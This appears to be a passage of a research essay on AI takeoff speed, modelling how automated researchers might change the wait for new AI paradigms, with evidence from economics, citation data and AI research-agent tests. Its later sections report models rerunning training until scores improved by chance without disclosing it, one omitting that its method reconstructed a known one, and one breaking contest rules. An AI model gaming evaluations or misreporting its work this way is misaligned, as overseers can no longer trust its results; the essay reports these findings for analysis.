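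Other models of technology use the same mathematics but include no researchers. In Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman's *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019), any combination of existing items can produce a new one, so arrivals speed up as items accumulate. In a numerical example that starts with ten items, the average wait for a new one falls from 9.6 units of time at the start to 0.6 once there are a hundred. The number of items becomes infinite after 242 units on average, with a standard deviation of 12.

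This result depends on old items staying useful. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2014) finds that if inventions go out of date on a characteristic time scale, there is no singularity and new inventions eventually arrive at a roughly steady rate. The same could happen with paradigms, since a new one can make much of the work done under the old one useless, as happens to the components in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model.

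### Have waits been shrinking?

In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2007) suggests that the waits between historical revolutions have halved each time. His list starts with modern humans leaving Africa, about 41,000 years before 2040, and continues through agriculture, writing and printing to the World Wide Web. Each entry is half as far from 2040 as the one before, so the series would end around that year.

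Schmidhuber advises readers to treat the list skeptically, partly because people may give longer periods the same space in memory and history books the further back they look. In that case, a list of turning points would show halving intervals regardless of what happened. The list also includes the Mongol Empire and post-war pop culture, so someone else could easily have chosen different entries. The list of general purpose technologies shows no such regular pattern.

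*Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* reaches a related conclusion from data on cities. In its growth equations, major innovations have to come faster and faster as population grows to avoid stagnation or collapse. This is a condition for continued growth, not a forecast that the innovations will arrive in time.

Observing the first few waits after automation would not help much either. The second wait is shorter than the first 61% of the time when d is 2, and still 44% of the time when d is 4, where the waits get longer on average. Ord makes a more general point that also applies here: whether the total is finite depends on the whole series, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it.

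### A minimum wait

Researchers still have to train and test systems that use a new paradigm, however quickly they find it. If successive paradigms are always at least three months apart, the length of a large training run, infinitely many cannot arrive in a finite time, so there is no singularity for any values of θ, m and d.

With d at 2, the fifth wait averages 3.5 months and the sixth would average 2.2, so the three-month minimum takes effect from the sixth paradigm, though some waits would reach it earlier by chance. The seventh paradigm arrives just before the five-year mark, when the infinite series would have been almost over. After that, four new paradigms arrive each year. If the three months are added to each search instead of overlapping with it, only three paradigms arrive in the first five years.

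Four tenfold gains a year would still multiply research effort by 10,000. Ord expects growth in an intelligence explosion to follow a rough pattern in which it accelerates while generation times fall, settles at a much faster exponential rate once they stop falling, and then levels off near a ceiling.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that retraining would slow an explosion without blocking it, because companies can shorten training runs. After a twofold gain in training efficiency, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time if it can spread the work over enough chips. Forethought estimates that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, and that the need to retrain raises this to six. In a simulation where the first training run takes 100 days, software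 becomes infinitely good after 16 months, compared with five months without retraining. Ord thinks training times would eventually reach a minimum. If they do, the simulation's infinite endpoint is impossible.

Shortening training also leaves less of each gain for research effort. Suppose a company uses a factor of two from each tenfold gain to halve its training time, so that research effort grows only fivefold. With θ at 0.5, m^θ falls from 3.16 to 2.24. If d is 2, m^θ is still larger, but the waits shrink by only 11% each time and add up to about 17 years instead of five. If d is 2.5, the waits get longer each time.

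Some paradigms might need more than a training run. If each paradigm depended on a new generation of chip-making machines, the minimum wait could be decades, and the waits in the d = 2 case would never shrink.

Software would also reach its limit long before the number of paradigms became infinite. Davidson and Houlden estimate that the ceiling on all software is between six and sixteen factors of ten away, enough for six to sixteen tenfold paradigms. With d at 2 and a three-month minimum, the sixth would arrive after 4.7 years on average and the sixteenth after 7.2. With d at 4, the sixth would arrive after 21 years and the sixteenth after about 290.

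## When a new paradigm arrives after research is automated

A fixed arrival rate delays the next paradigm, but it doesn't limit how fast AI improves once that paradigm arrives. In the worked example, a field with h fixed at 0.1 per year waits at its ceiling for ten years on average. If the new paradigm also allows a 1,000-fold gain, human researchers would take 6.3 years to achieve it, while the automated researchers already in place would take 1.15 years.

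### What builds up during the wait

The field may also have far more computing power by then. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the term "hardware overhang" for an abundance of cheap and powerful hardware for running AI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) had already listed plentiful hardware as one of three ways AI could take off rapidly, along with faster hardware and smarter software.

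Suppose companies keep buying chips during the plateau, so that their compute doubles every two years. This rate is modest compared with the growth in compute used to train machine learning models, which has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). After ten years the companies have 32 times as much compute. If they use it to run 32 times as many AI researchers, research effort is 960 times the human level, and with λ at 0.5, progress is 31 times the human rate. The 1,000-fold gain then takes about eleven weeks.

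In the past, companies often needed more compute before they could make full use of a new method. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* points out that five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, and that companies spent most of that time scaling up. A company that already owns huge data centres could skip this stage, which is one reason Kokotajlo expects a later takeoff to be faster.

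A new paradigm that arrives later can also bring a larger initial jump in efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with compute. If a new method is ten times as efficient as the old one at today's scale and a hundred times as efficient at the scale of 2036, a field that finds it in 2036 gets the hundredfold gain in one step. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* notes that such methods could support arguments for or against a software intelligence explosion. They help most if the stock of chips has been growing, and less if it is fixed.

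Compute may not keep building up during a plateau. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models AI companies that slow down or pause, and assumes that installed compute keeps growing whatever they do, so they reach each later level of capability with more of it. That assumption is reasonable for a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, but over a ten-year plateau, investors might stop paying for new chips while the old ones wore out.

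### Byrnes's argument for a sudden takeoff

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) predicts a long wait followed by very fast progress. Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, thinks the next paradigm will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, with language models helping the search only as ordinary tools do. (A fixed arrival rate of 0.08 per year would give just over a 50% chance of arrival in that range.) Superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, might then follow within two years of the first clear signs of the new approach.

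The argument starts from the claim that language models will never become superintelligent, however much companies scale them up or add to them. Byrnes mostly leaves this claim undefended, but does argue that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to the level of existing human knowledge and then stops helping. In a June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), Byrnes regrets the word "plateau", because language models might keep improving at some things for years, as chess engines do, and still always be bad at others that matter more.

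This premise looks weaker than it did in 2025. Byrnes gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that billions of dollars might not have solved, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026. But VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. Byrnes's own test, founding and running a company without human help, is also very different from proving a theorem. The news site Transformer reports in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working, although leading researchers such as Yann LeCun still think it is a dead end.

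Byrnes's second premise is that a far more powerful approach exists, and the evidence is the human brain. The cortex consists of about a hundred million similar units, and nobody knows how they work. But people have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify the rest of the body, and humans invented farming, science and rockets without any redesign of the brain. Byrnes concludes that the brain's learning method must be fairly simple, even if it is hard to find, and expects it to need about a thousandth of the compute used to train a language model in 2022, so a single gaming graphics card might be enough.

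Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff because he also thinks such a system will be almost finished once it does anything impressive. He guesses that going from that point to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, whereas the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* implies millions. In his view, a system that doesn't imitate people has to develop human-level skill by itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. By the time it can do intellectual work that language models can't, all the difficult parts must already be in place, and extra speed, size and copies would take it well past human ability.

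Thirty human researchers could do 30 person-years of work in a year, so this takeoff doesn't need automated research. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, progress is fast because an enormous automated workforce does an enormous amount of work. If automated researchers sped up Byrnes's remaining work by the worked example's factor of 5.5, the year would shrink to about ten weeks.

Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that the core learning methods of language models have become only about ten times as efficient since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and a correction to how developers balance model size against data. Byrnes uses this history as evidence that a new paradigm might not need a very long series of improvements to become efficient.

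One of the checks uses GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which a developer matched seven years later for 1/600 of the cost. Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to tuning the software to the machines. A brain-like system would not depend on training data in the same way, so perhaps only the last two factors, which multiply to 12.5, would have a counterpart. At the pace in the worked example, automated researchers would make a 12.5-fold gain in five months. The breakdown is a guess, though, and Byrnes doesn't consider such analogies strong evidence either way.

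### Worse versions first

Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, argues in a reply to Byrnes that people will first have a weaker version of the new paradigm. It might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses over a lifetime, and improving it would take a while. Developers might also combine it with language models, in which case its arrival could look like a bend in an existing trend. Greenblatt expects that someone with a large cluster will automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He estimates that takeoff will last six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

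The worked example has room for a 1,000-fold improvement, so automated researchers would close a gap of that size in fourteen months. Stockpiled compute lets a company run the crude version early, which gives everyone else some warning. But once researchers have closed the gap, the same chips can do 1,000 times as much.

Byrnes accepts that weaker versions will come first, but doubts that anyone will care about them, because they won't do anything that language models can't already do. Byrnes also thinks AlphaZero shows that going from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one takes very little extra work, whereas Greenblatt estimates that this step takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. That would be a serious obstacle for a researcher with one graphics card, but much less of one for a company with data centres ready to use.

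Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had a similar dispute a few years earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that before people build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly worse version. He therefore expected world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubled over a one-year period. Yudkowsky cited the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' airplane as counterexamples because they had no slightly worse forerunners. He also cited humans, who have only about four times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

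Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their technology, so it left large gains untouched, while AI companies would not overlook a cheap way to make their products ten times better. (Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.)

That reply assumes that companies are paying attention to the right approach. Few people work on a new technology while it is worse than the old one, which leaves more room for a sudden gain when everyone switches. Suppose a new approach starts at 1% of the old one's performance, and the old one has stopped improving. Ten researchers double the new approach's performance every year, so it catches up after 6.6 years. Then 990 others join them. With λ at 0.5, progress becomes ten times as fast, and performance rises 1,000-fold in the following year. Worse versions did come first, as Christiano predicted, and anyone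 who read the ten researchers' papers could have followed the approach for years, but someone who tracked only the best available system would have seen no change for 6.6 years.

Companies might also have the next approach ready before they need it. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten post, predicts that if scaling stalls, companies will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, and progress will then resume at the old rate. The disruption would be mild, but only if a good proposal already exists.

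### Training runs and components

Developers have to train each new model, which takes time. According to Forethought, this training time slows a software explosion more if automation comes suddenly than if companies have time to shorten their training runs first. A new paradigm that arrives with little warning is closer to the sudden case. If training runs take three months, Forethought thinks an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless companies can make large gains without retraining.

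The eleven-week burst calculated earlier is shorter than a single such run, so training time would limit the pace no matter how many chips and researchers had accumulated. Byrnes expects less delay because researchers working on an obscure approach don't want to wait a year for a result. They therefore have good reason to speed up training early on, and runs might then take a couple of weeks.

A new paradigm may also need complementary components, like those in Helpman and Trajtenberg's model. Thirty times as many researchers could develop these in four months instead of ten years if the components are software, but hardware may also need new factories, which research alone can't build. One commenter on Byrnes's essay asks whether a sufficiently different paradigm would need a new type of hardware. If it did, the stockpiled chips would be of little use, and new ones could take years.

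### Three meanings of takeoff speed

People who disagree about takeoff speed are sometimes measuring different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. A takeoff is fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades to centuries. If human-level AI itself requires the new paradigm, the takeoff starts only after the wait for that paradigm. If language models reach human level first and only superintelligence requires the new paradigm, the whole wait is part of the takeoff.

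The AI Futures Project estimates that 1.5 years will pass between the automated coder and AI that outperforms the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Progress could be steady throughout that period, or there could be a year of waiting and then six months of very rapid progress.

The time to the next paradigm, the speed of progress after it arrives, and the average over both are clearer as separate figures. Astral Codex Ten estimates the time to the next paradigm using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something equally important is nine more years, with a one in four chance of three years or less. The chance of no arrival within t years is 9/(9 + t), which is the record rule with a constant amount of research per year. If research effort rose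 thirtyfold, the record rule would cut the median wait to about sixteen weeks.

The next table gives all three figures for the worked example, with one change: the old paradigm reaches its ceiling on the day research effort jumps thirtyfold. Each row uses the rule's median wait. Compute doubles every two years, and this speeds up the work after the new paradigm arrives. (If it sped up the search too, the wait with θ at 0.5 would be about six weeks shorter.)

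| Rule | Wait for the next paradigm (years) | Time to use its 1,000-fold room (months) | Average gain per year over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate | 6.9 | 4 | 2.6-fold |
| θ = 0.5 | 1.3 | 11 | 24-fold |
| Record draws | 0.33 | 13 | 131-fold |
| θ = 0.5, more searching at the ceiling | 0.25 | 13 | 166-fold |
| θ = 1 | 0.23 | 13 | 177-fold |

The fixed rate has the longest wait and the lowest average, which is below the threefold a year that human researchers achieve within a paradigm. It also has by far the fastest progress after the new paradigm arrives, because compute has grown elevenfold during the wait. If compute did not grow, using up the room would take fourteen months under every rule, and only the waits and averages would differ. Schaefer and colleagues' maturity rule would match the fixed rate if h were 0.1 at the ceiling, since h stops rising there.

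If new paradigms arrive at a fixed rate, then three years into the wait for the next one, software efficiency would be no higher than it was at automation. But compute would have grown to 2.8 times its starting level, enough to cut the time needed to use the next paradigm from fourteen months to eight.

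## Whether automated researchers would speed up the search

A thirtyfold jump in research effort cuts the median wait for a new paradigm from seven years to twelve weeks if θ is 1, and leaves it unchanged if θ is 0. The worked examples assumed values of θ because nobody has measured it for human researchers or AI systems. There is some evidence about what fields gain from having more researchers, and about what AI systems can and can't currently invent.

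### How much research a field can use

Trammell starts from the observation that duplicating work adds far less in research than in ordinary production. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, because it can do everything twice. But if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of their discovery is almost worthless. More researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

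Trammell calls the means of doing this parallelization technology. One example is Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents, which lets a single project make use of more computing at once. Useful research effort, E, is then the smaller of two quantities:

E = min(S, P)

S is raw research effort, as before, and P is the most research that current parallelization technology can use. Trammell thinks S has usually been smaller than P, because research has grown slowly enough for P to keep up. A sudden jump in S could push it above P.

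Under this rule, θ depends on how much research effort increases. Suppose the arrival rate h is proportional to useful effort, and a field can use five times as much research as it used to do. Then θ is 1 for the first fivefold increase and 0 beyond it. A thirtyfold jump in research raises h from 0.1 to only 0.5 per year, and the median wait is 1.4 years. Calculating θ from only the size of the jump and the two arrival rates would give 0.47. If the limit P doubles every year after the jump, the median wait falls to just under a year, which is still about four times as long as if the field could use all the new researchers at once.

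The long-run outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology, P, improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases for a field in which AI systems do all the research and better algorithms increase the supply of research. If P grows at least as fast as the supply of research, the standard models are right. If it grows more slowly than the supply of research but faster than the algorithms improve, progress still accelerates without limit but takes longer to do so. If it grows only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Historical estimates of the returns parameter r don't show which case applies, because they come from years when researchers were in shorter supply than ways of organising them.

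A company could not run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result, however many chips it had. Trammell points out that even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. Light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could store them all. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and good choices depend on earlier results. Experiments also contain steps that have to happen in order, which is one source of the minimum waits between paradigms.

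Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* gives a small example of this dependence. It describes 153 runs in which AI models worked alone, some for more than a week, on training a small language model, nanoGPT, to a fixed standard in as few training steps as possible. In one run, Anthropic's Opus 5 retuned a setting it had tuned earlier, and the new value produced a record because the rest of the recipe had changed. A second agent that tested the same value on the first day would probably have found no improvement.

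The best run, by Anthropic's Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, compared with a human record of 2,600. It had closed 41% of the gap to that record after one day and 82% after almost nine days, so about nine times as much work doubled the improvement. This shows that improvements got harder to find as one agent worked for longer, but it doesn't show what nine agents could have done in a day.

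Trammell's proposed experiment would get closer to an answer. Researchers would give larger and larger populations of agents a well-defined problem, such as nanoGPT, for a fixed period. They would find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, then measure how far better coordination tools move it. But a larger population also makes more progress in that period, so it reaches the harder improvements sooner. Comparing nine agents working for one day with one agent working for nine days would avoid this problem, since the total effort is the same and any difference must come from working in parallel.

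So far there is only partial evidence of this kind. *AgentRxiv* (2025) compared three automated laboratories running in parallel with a single one. The three reached given levels of accuracy sooner, but they cost $280 instead of $92, and some of their work was redundant. Even a full version of Trammell's experiment would measure λ, which is how improvements to an existing design respond to the number of researchers, and θ could well be lower.

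### Compute for experiments

Even well-organised researchers may be limited by a shortage of computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose labour and compute start with equal weight, and labour rises thirtyfold while compute stays the same. Useful research then rises about twelvefold with an elasticity of 2.6, 5.5-fold with an elasticity of 1, and not at all with an elasticity of 0.

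Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies greatly increased their compute per employee. If companies readily use more of whichever input gets cheaper, the two inputs must be good substitutes, and on this basis Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58.

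They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments at close to the scale of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that experiments near their scale became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. This version gives an estimate of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra large experiments.

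The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. A different constant ratio would give the same estimates, but any constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and that number is the input whose effect they wanted to measure. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, and cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments, whereas the one-third assumption implies 25%.

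Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. That would be expensive with human staff, so they suggest using AI labour instead, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

How much compute limits the search for a new paradigm depends largely on the scale at which the paradigm's advantages appear. Byrnes thinks that a brain-like system might run on one gaming graphics card, in which case compute would hardly limit the search. But the advantage of transformers over older networks grows with scale, so small experiments understate it. Suppose a company can run 100 large tests a year and one candidate in 1,000 works, so that h is 0.1. Thirty times as many researchers will propose thirty times as many candidates, but the company can still test only 100 a year, so the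 extra researchers help only if they choose better candidates to test. If more careful selection triples the chance that a tested candidate works, h rises to 0.3, which corresponds to a θ of 0.32 over the thirtyfold increase in researchers.

### A company with less time

No company has received thirty times as many researchers overnight, but we can ask how much a company would lose with far fewer. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies with the same total compute. NormalCorp resembles a future AI company and has 4,000 researchers and engineers working for a year. SlowCorp has 800, none better than today's median, and only a week. AutomatedCorp has 200,000, all world-class, who work fifty times as fast and so do fifty years of work in one year.

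Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If cutting labour that much slows progress so greatly, raising it by a similar amount should speed progress up a lot. Greenblatt therefore expects AutomatedCorp to make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and probably about twenty times.

We can turn these guesses into exponents. NormalCorp has 250 times as much researcher time as SlowCorp, and a tenfold difference in progress implies an exponent of 0.42. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much as NormalCorp, and a twentyfold difference implies 0.38. Both exponents would be lower if staff quality explained some of the difference. So an exponent well below a half is consistent with a comparison meant to show that automation would speed up research enormously. At 0.38, thirty times as much research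 makes progress only 3.6 times as fast.

The exponent for the number of researchers alone probably falls as that number grows. Greenblatt's figures are roughly consistent with an exponent of 0.7 for an increase from 800 people to 4,000, and 0.3 for an increase from 4,000 to 200,000. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses 0.75 throughout, so a thirtyfold increase in researchers produces about thirteen times as much progress. But it also gives a reason to expect the exponent to fall: a growing workforce would first divide up the tasks that are easiest to divide.

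One objection is that a loss can hurt more than an equal gain helps. A wheat field yields far less with a hundredth of its usual water, but not far more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt replies that the compute used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without leaving some narrow range in which both inputs matter. He also imagines aliens who do research fifty times more slowly than people. A human company would look to them the way AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they could worry just as reasonably that its extra speed would be wasted.

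This is a good argument against assuming that returns happen to run out at the human level, but it is weaker if there is direct evidence that large experiments are already the scarce input. The guess also probably overstates the true loss from having less labour. Companies have had years to adapt their methods to their staff and chips, whereas SlowCorp loses most of its labour suddenly. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's limits would have automated more of its routine work and would cope much better.

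### Large fields of science

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, found that new papers displaced established ones less often as human research fields grew. They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Their measure counts a paper as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the older work it built on.

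The next table gives their estimates for fields of three sizes. The last column is the share of highly disruptive papers multiplied by the number of papers.

| Papers published in the field per year | Share that are disruptive | Share that are highly disruptive | Highly disruptive papers per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

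(Highly disruptive papers are those in the top 5% on the measure.)

A field's most-cited papers are also more likely to keep their rank when the field publishes more papers each year. The correlation between the ranking of the fifty most-cited papers in one year and the next is 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

The number of highly disruptive papers still rises as a field grows, even though their share falls. A hundredfold increase in papers goes with about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, an elasticity of 0.42. For the last tenfold increase, the elasticity is only 0.22. If highly disruptive papers are a fair stand-in for new paradigms, and papers for research effort, then θ for human researchers is low but above zero, and it falls as a field grows.

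Chu and Evans suggest two causes. When readers have too many papers to read, they understand each new one by relating it to work they already know, so authors tie their ideas to that work and avoid anything too unfamiliar. New ideas also compete for attention, and if they arrive too quickly, none has time to spread through the field. Chu and Evans compare this to dropping sand on a pile. If each grain has time to settle, a single one can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when grains fall quickly, the small avalanches interfere with each other.

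Large fields also tend to be old, so they may have used up more of their easy discoveries. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, find that a tenfold increase in papers raises the year-to-year correlation of the rankings by 0.09, about as much as fifteen years of ageing. Size therefore seems to matter separately from age. They cannot directly rule out that some of the causation runs the other way, with fields growing because they have settled on a productive set of ideas. But they also find that the same authors cite the best-known papers more often when their field is larger, which fits the crowded-attention explanation.

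### Teams of copies

Much of this crowding comes from limits on what people can read, which need not apply to AI systems. A new AI researcher can start with everything its colleagues know, because it can have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and be given the same information. AI researchers can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell therefore thinks switching from human to machine research could cause a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. AI researchers also won't leave to start a rival company, and in some growth models this alone would speed up progress considerably.

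Being copies makes AI researchers easy to coordinate, but it also makes them alike. Trammell says a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, by training copies differently or letting them learn from different experiences, but according to Trammell, AI teams are much less varied at present.

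Prime Intellect's runs partly support this. It tested 18 models from several companies without internet access, and nearly all of them found the same winning ideas. None produced a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled techniques already in the literature. The better models did better because they ran their experiments more carefully, repeating borderline tests and retrying failed ideas once the recipe had changed. However, if only a few ideas work on this problem, any good researchers would find the same ones. The lack of new methods is stronger evidence than the overlap in winning ideas, because it suggests that the models' failed attempts were not very varied either.

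Similarity among automated researchers matters much more for finding a new paradigm than for making ordinary improvements. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the crucial idea is among those a given model would ever think of. With enough copies, the company will soon have tried all of that model's ideas, and adding more copies won't raise the chance above 20%. Five models with independent ideas would have a 67% chance between them, but if their ideas overlap as much as Prime Intellect's results suggest, the chance would be much closer to 20%.

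For a company in this position, θ would change over time. The first copies would each try something new, so h would rise almost in proportion to their number. Once the copies began to repeat each other, θ would fall towards zero until a new model produced different ideas.

### What AI systems can invent

The Jones equation counts all research in the same units, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems need both efficiency and capability. Efficiency supplies more labour for tasks they can already do, capability widens the range of tasks they can do, and each limits what the other can achieve.

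The tasks AI can't do could hold back the search for paradigms more than other research. Suppose AI can do 73% of the tasks involved in improving existing models, but only 35% of those involved in searching for a new paradigm. By Tadepalli's figures, a company could then do thirty times as much ordinary research but only three times as much effective searching.

The most direct test of invention so far comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI models to develop a new method for training a language model further after its initial training. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

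Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for the extra time it added to training. Without the adjustment, and judged generously, it achieved 35%. It also seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described some repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither write-up made this clear, so a company using such systems would need people to check every result.

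Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did better, but their results are hard to interpret because their training data probably included the paper. Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of the human one, which it did not mention. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the human method but stopped after several experiments failed. These results provide little evidence about invention, but they suggest that having the right idea is not enough, since neither model fully matched a method it apparently remembered.

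The test is also harsh in one respect, because it compares the AI models with a human project that succeeded. Many human teams with the same budget would have found nothing, though nobody knows what fraction. If one human attempt in fifty produces a method this good, we should expect two attempts by AI models to fail even if the models are exactly as good as people. On the other hand, the human method was an improvement within the current paradigm, and a new paradigm would presumably be harder to find.

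Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record on nanoGPT, but made no progress on the task that required inventing a method. Sol closed 36% of the nanoGPT gap and achieved 15% of the gain on the invention task. Skill at improving a known recipe through quick experiments seems to be a poor guide to skill at invention, although one invention task is limited evidence.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. In a related article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team explains the consequence using Amdahl's law, the principle that the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can become. If engineering takes up 80% of a project and agents do it 100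 times as fast, the project goes 4.8 times as fast. If a search for a new paradigm is half engineering, the same agents would not quite double its speed.

Epoch AI also tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Writing reports about AI is very different from inventing new kinds of AI, but a tendency to settle on a familiar first idea would particularly hinder a search for a new paradigm.

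*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports a contrary result from a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Two earlier models could not improve on the best known solution, but Fable found a technique that cut the training time by 7.6%. Fable also broke the intended rules in several ways, and people had to remove those gains by hand. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far higher on their test than models from a year earlier would have, so any of these findings may soon be out of date.

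### Why mathematics is different

The strongest evidence that AI systems can find new ideas comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published by the LessWrong writer djbinder in early December 2026, counts progress on the 100 most-discussed open problems. During a wave of AI results, 32 of them were solved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The annual rate was more than sixty times the earlier average. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human ones over the past decade, so the AI systems were not just good at finding counterexamples.

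Some of these results depended on very large numbers of agents. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is about a century of non-stop work in less than four days, so research on a single problem can be highly parallel. But nobody has published what 1,000 agents would have achieved in the same time, so we can't calculate an elasticity. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. This dispute matters here because the method is the part of the solution most like a new paradigm.

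In mathematics, researchers know exactly what would count as a solution, and a computer can check a formal proof at little cost. Suppose one idea in 10,000 works. Checking all 10,000 costs $10,000 if each check costs a dollar, but $10 billion if each check requires a $1 million training run. Thirty times as many agents working on mathematics can therefore produce and check almost thirty times as many ideas, but the same increase in AI researchers may bring a smaller gain because they have to share the same computers.

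Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is plausible. AI would quickly get better at tasks that are easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding, but improve less at other tasks. In AI research, that could mean growth spurts within the current paradigm while the search for the next one lags.

Mathematicians also invent methods, so the contrast is not absolute. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm for multiplying large matrices in about n^2.25 operations, as Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Decades of human work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Finding such an algorithm takes as much invention as many advances in AI. But a proof shows how fast the algorithm is, whereas researchers usually have to train a large version of a new kind of neural network to find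 out how well it performs at scale. If human or AI mathematicians learned to predict that performance from theory, the search for paradigms would become much more like mathematics, and θ would rise.

### Tools and researchers

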